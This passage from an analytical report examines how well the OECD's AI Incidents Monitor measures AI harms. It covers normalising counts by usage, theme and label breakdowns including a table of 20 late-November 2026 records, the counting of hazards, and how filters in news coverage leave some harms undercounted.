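Dividing the incident count by how much people use AI would come closer to measuring whether AI is becoming safer. If AIM's incidents rose 3.5-fold while use rose fivefold, incidents per unit of use would have fallen by 30%. The absolute count still matters to a regulator that has to investigate every case, because there can be many more victims even when the rate falls.

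AI use can't be measured in a single unit. Robotaxi use could be measured in miles driven, chatbot use in conversations or hours, and use of a system that screens benefit claims in the number of decisions. Adding these together would make little sense, so each kind of system needs its own incident rate. Counting only users can also mislead, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week is much less exposed than someone who relies on it daily for medical advice.

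Some of AIM's records do not fit a usage rate. The victim of a sexual deepfake may never have used AI, and one person with an image generator can harm hundreds of others. The relevant denominator might be the number of images produced or people at risk, but both are hard to measure. Forecasts of job losses and warnings about future weapons do not yet correspond to any use, so the calculation would have to exclude such hazards.

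Dividing incidents by use also doesn't correct for changes in news coverage. If use doubled, the true rate of harm stayed constant and journalists became twice as likely to report each case, AIM's incident count would quadruple and incidents per unit of use would appear to double. The method works best where someone other than a journalist has to report the harm, as with crashes that companies must disclose to a road-safety regulator. Comparing those reports with AIM's records of the same crashes would also show how the share of crashes that the media covers changes over time.

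## How the incidents break down, and how news coverage shapes the picture, 2022 to 2026

The OECD's February 2026 study groups AIM's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media (images, audio and video that AI generates or alters), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes' share of coverage grew over time, some themes came and went, and others declined. The study's abstract does not include the full list of themes, how the OECD formed them, their shares of coverage or which pattern each followed.

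A theme's share of incidents can fall while its number of incidents rises. AIM's monthly average rose 3.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a theme whose share of records halved would still have had 75% more records at the end. Its count would have fallen only if its share had dropped by more than 71%. Shares based on articles can also differ from shares based on records, because a single heavily covered story can raise a theme's share of articles while adding at most one record.

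Two other sources give a rough idea of the mix of incidents. Booth reports that incidents in the AIID, a separate database, grew unevenly across types of risk and shifted from autonomous vehicles towards deepfakes. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined AIM with the AIID and a third database, the AIAAIC Repository, and used language models to remove hazards and merge duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, 6,129 of them from AIM alone. Malicious actors and misuse accounted for 43% of the combined set, and failures and limitations of AI systems for 13%.

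Those percentages can't be applied to AIM alone, because the combined set includes 2,872 incidents from the other two databases. The combined set has 3,828 misuse incidents, so misuse could make up anywhere from 16% of the AIM portion, if all 2,872 of the other incidents involved misuse, to 62%, if none did.

### Incidents and hazards

The split between incidents and hazards is the only breakdown with published figures for the whole of AIM. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or 37% of the total. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) reports that in August 2024 AIM marked 25% of its records as a "future threat". The two figures do not establish a trend, because Ledford's searches covered only US records from January 2023 onwards, and the OECD has since replaced the classifier and begun relabelling old records.

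The OECD does not appear to have published dated percentages for the finer severity levels, which no longer appear in the listings, or for industry, harm type, affected stakeholder and AI principle. AIM's site offers summary statistics for any search, but these change as the database changes. Outside researchers can't easily calculate the missing percentages themselves. Mengesha and colleagues found that the site limits downloads to 100 results at a time, and the bulk file that Ledford tried in 2024 lacked the stakeholder labels.

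### Twenty records from late November 2026

Of the 20 records on the OECD's listing of 28 November 2026, nine are labelled incidents and 11 are labelled hazards. The records are all dated 26 or 27 November, so they can't be used to estimate the make-up of the whole database.

| Label | All 20 records | 9 incidents | 11 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Industry** | | | |
| Government, security and defence | 7 | 3 | 4 |
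| Digital security | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Media, social platforms and marketing | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Harm type** | | | |
| Public interest | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Human or fundamental rights | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Economic or property | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Reputational | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Physical (death or injury) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Psychological | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Affected stakeholder** | | | |
| General public | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Business | 4 | 1 | 3 |
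| Workers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Children | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **AI principle** | | | |
| Safety | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Robustness and digital security | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Democracy and human autonomy | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Transparency and explainability | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A record can have several labels of each kind, and the table leaves out some of the rarer labels. Two of the hazards have no labels.

The largest industry category, "government, security and defence", includes records about military vehicles under development in the United States, deepfakes in the Brazilian and Spanish elections, and a Ukrainian soldier whom Russian intelligence deceived with fake dating profiles. The label therefore covers both the use of AI by governments and its use against them. No record on the page is about autonomous vehicles on public roads.

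Half the records have the public-interest harm label, which is just as broad. AIM applied it to exam cheating in Portugal, the leak of Ukrainian military positions and a warning about attacks on German banks. The only record labelled with physical harm is about the US military vehicles, and nobody has been hurt in that case. That record would appear under both death and injury in a chart of AIM's harm types unless the reader first excluded hazards.

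"General public" is the most common stakeholder, again listed in half the records. The label is accurate for an incident involving a national election, but it gives little information about who bears the harm.

Leaving out hazards changes the ranking of the AI principles. Safety comes first among all 20 records, with eight, but only two of those are incidents. Democracy and transparency lead among incidents, with three each. The two safety incidents are the arrest of a former Australian deputy mayor over AI-generated child abuse material and an AI-generated Dostoevsky that delivers Kremlin propaganda on Russian state television, though safety is a surprising label for the second. None of the 20 records has the accountability or sustainability label.

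### Should a warning count as a hazard?

A single record can cover one speech or thousands of pieces of content. The 28 November page has one hazard for Pope Leo XIV telling a Vatican assembly that the militarisation of AI threatens peace, one for a JP Morgan forecast that AI could displace up to 24 million knowledge workers in five years, and one for the Pentagon's development of combat vehicles and naval drones that identify targets automatically. The Brazilian election record is also a single record, though it covers more than 2,500 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated political content.

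There is a good case for recording hazards, since a monitor that recorded only harm would be of little use for preventing it. Estonia's government assessed 14 AI tools and advised people to stop using three of them because of data-security risks, and other governments could act on those findings now. Japan's military has begun to deploy interceptor drones that identify targets and guide themselves, and a record made today would help investigators if one later hit the wrong target. Even a general warning can be informative. The head of Germany's financial regulator, who warned of a large AI-driven cyberattack, probably knows more about German banks' weaknesses than most journalists do.

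The case against counting such records is that they make the total harder to interpret. Building an autonomous weapon fits the OECD's definition of a hazard, but a speech about such weapons does not fit it well and raises the count without increasing the danger. AIM counted the German regulator's warning and a similar one from a Bank of Japan director as two hazards, although they have the same date and describe much the same risk. AIM also classified a South Korean investigation into AI-assisted cheating in medical licensing exams as a hazard, even though the authorities found no evidence that AI was involved.

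Of the 11 hazards, five are general warnings or forecasts, five involve a particular product, programme or use of AI, and one is the South Korean investigation. The objection applies most strongly to the warnings and forecasts. They are useful for learning what officials and experts fear, but counting them together with weapons programmes and unsafe products makes the total hard to interpret. A separate label for general warnings would solve most of the problem.

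### What the "workers" label misses

Ledford's study is the most detailed outside test of one AIM label. Ledford searched for US records from 1 January 2023 to 1 August 2024 that listed workers as affected stakeholders, and found 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports, about 11 reports each. AIM marked 35% of the incidents (about 210) as future threats, compared with 25% of its records overall. These described something that might happen to workers, such as losing their jobs to automation.

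Among records that listed workers, the share that were future threats varied widely by industry. It was 69% in healthcare, 63% in government and defence, 28% in mobility and autonomous vehicles, and 24% in education. Reading the worker count as a measure of harm already done would therefore overstate that harm much more in healthcare than in education.

Ledford's main criticism is that "workers" was the only labour-related term AIM offered. It covered both people whose jobs AI changes or replaces and engineers under pressure to build AI. No label separated hiring from firing, or shift scheduling from surveillance. Ledford also read through candidate cases in the AIID, found 57 about labour, and needed 33 labels to describe the technology, task, risk and policy area involved. A labour ministry searching AIM could not make those distinctions, so it could not use the results to identify which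 workplace practice to regulate.

News coverage added another distortion. Records that listed workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage of copyright and the use of performers' likenesses. Ledford argues that AIM probably over-represents such sectors, though the study has no independent count of harmed workers to check this. Reporters also frame the same facts differently. When Amazon's experimental recruiting tool turned out to discriminate against women, some articles blamed sexist training data, while others described such algorithms as better than human judgement. If an automated labeller reads only a few articles, its labels can reflect their framing.

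These records predate the switch to language models, and the old stakeholder classifier had an F1 score of only 67%. Better models can reduce errors, but they can't separate cases that the labels don't distinguish. The four worker records on the 28 November page still have little in common: JP Morgan's forecast, planned layoffs at the software company SAP, an Iranian video threatening American companies' offices, and the deceived Ukrainian soldier.

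*AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes a way to assess AI risks by the severity of harm. It praises AIM as a rare source of information on who is affected, but notes that AIM extracts this information automatically, mainly from news articles. The paper uses the AIAAIC Repository instead.

### How two equally common harms get very different counts

Mislabelling affects only the harms that reach AIM, and most harms probably never do. In the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe, a harm is counted only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and discloses it, and the database then picks up the report and classifies it as within scope. The probability that a harm is counted is therefore the product of the probabilities of passing each step.

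Suppose driverless cars injure 1,000 people in a year, and faulty credit-scoring systems wrongly deny loans to another 1,000. The example below uses invented probabilities and combines the filters into four. Each percentage applies to the cases that passed the previous filter.

| Filter | Car injuries: chance of passing | Cases left | Loan refusals: chance of passing | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
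| Someone detects the harm | 90% | 900 | 40% | 400 |
| Someone attributes it to AI | 90% | 810 | 30% | 120 |
| Someone records it and makes it public | 80% | 648 | 20% | 24 |
| The monitor captures the report | 90% | 583 | 50% | 12 |

Each filter favours car injuries over loan refusals by at most a factor of four, but together the filters leave about 49 times as many records of car injuries. In a chart of the two harms, car injuries would make up 98% of the records. The chart would be just as misleading if the monitor classified every article perfectly, because most of the loan refusals are never reported in an article.

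### Which harms are likely to be missing

**Language and region.** Mengesha and colleagues expect that harms to well-resourced, English-speaking victims are the most likely to be included. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Neither group measures this bias in AIM. It was probably larger in the first version, which used only English-language articles. On the 28 November page, only five of the 20 records come from the United States or Australia, and South Korea alone has three. But none come from Africa, China or India, where AI very likely caused some harm in those two days.

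*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 incidents that the AIID added between February and April 2026. Much of the work went into finding cases that the database had previously missed, especially in non-English media. An AIID editor can decide to search a neglected country more closely, but AIM's daily pipeline has no equivalent step. AIM's coverage of such a country depends on which of its outlets Event Registry includes and how well Event Registry's tags identify their stories about AI.

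In the filter model, news outlets become less likely to report a harm as it becomes familiar. The first robotaxi to hit a pedestrian in a city is likely to make national news, while the fiftieth may not even make the local paper. This makes the OECD's theme shares particularly hard to interpret, because a declining share could mean that a technology became safer, that other themes grew faster or that editors lost interest. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when researchers compare two periods, but this bias changes as a harm becomes familiar, so it does not cancel out.

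Some harm from AI is slow, private or diffuse. Unlike a crash, which has a date and a place, a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user may develop over thousands of private messages. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which AI systems encouraged self-harm by US users, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching AIM records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

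They also estimated the number of such conversations from OpenAI's figures and usage data: about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These estimates are rough because they assume that people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT. Most of the conversations did not end in a death or injury that a newspaper could report, so the estimates and the few reported cases measure different things. Even so, the matching AIM records grew almost tenfold while the estimated number of harmful conversations grew by about two thirds. Conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated share with a harmful response fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimates suggest that chatbots became less dangerous per conversation, though a reader who had only AIM's count could easily conclude the opposite.

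Diffuse harm does sometimes make the news. One incident that Allmendinger and colleagues analyse is a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%. It probably helped that the victims were news organisations, since people who lose a little income to an algorithm can seldom report it in the news themselves.

**Confidential business failures.** A company may know exactly what its AI system did wrong and have detailed logs to prove it. Such a failure passes the first two filters but stays out of AIM unless the company, a regulator, a victim or a whistleblower makes it public. There is some evidence that companies rarely do so. Filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that the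 companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

That figure suggests that investor disclosures would add few cases to a news-based monitor. It does not measure how many failures remain secret, since all 1,901 were already public. Some were also too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet, and a company could have acknowledged an incident outside its filings. Failures inside private companies, which do not have to make these filings, are probably even harder to find.

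### The OECD's answer

The OECD has acknowledged since the launch that AIM covers only a subset of incidents, and AIM's method page calls the records a "useful starting point" for building evidence. The front page now describes AIM as a monitor of media discourse. By that description, the Pope's speech belongs in the database, and the heavy coverage of Hollywood reflects the news rather than an error.

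This defence is reasonable, but it does not cover every use the OECD proposes for the database. On the same front page, the OECD says that AIM offers insights into "the risks and harms of AI systems" and will help to show risk patterns over time. A record of media discourse can do that only where coverage follows harm fairly closely. Coverage is more likely to do so for fatal robotaxi crashes, which are hard to hide, than for unfair loan refusals, which applicants may never realise were made by an AI system.
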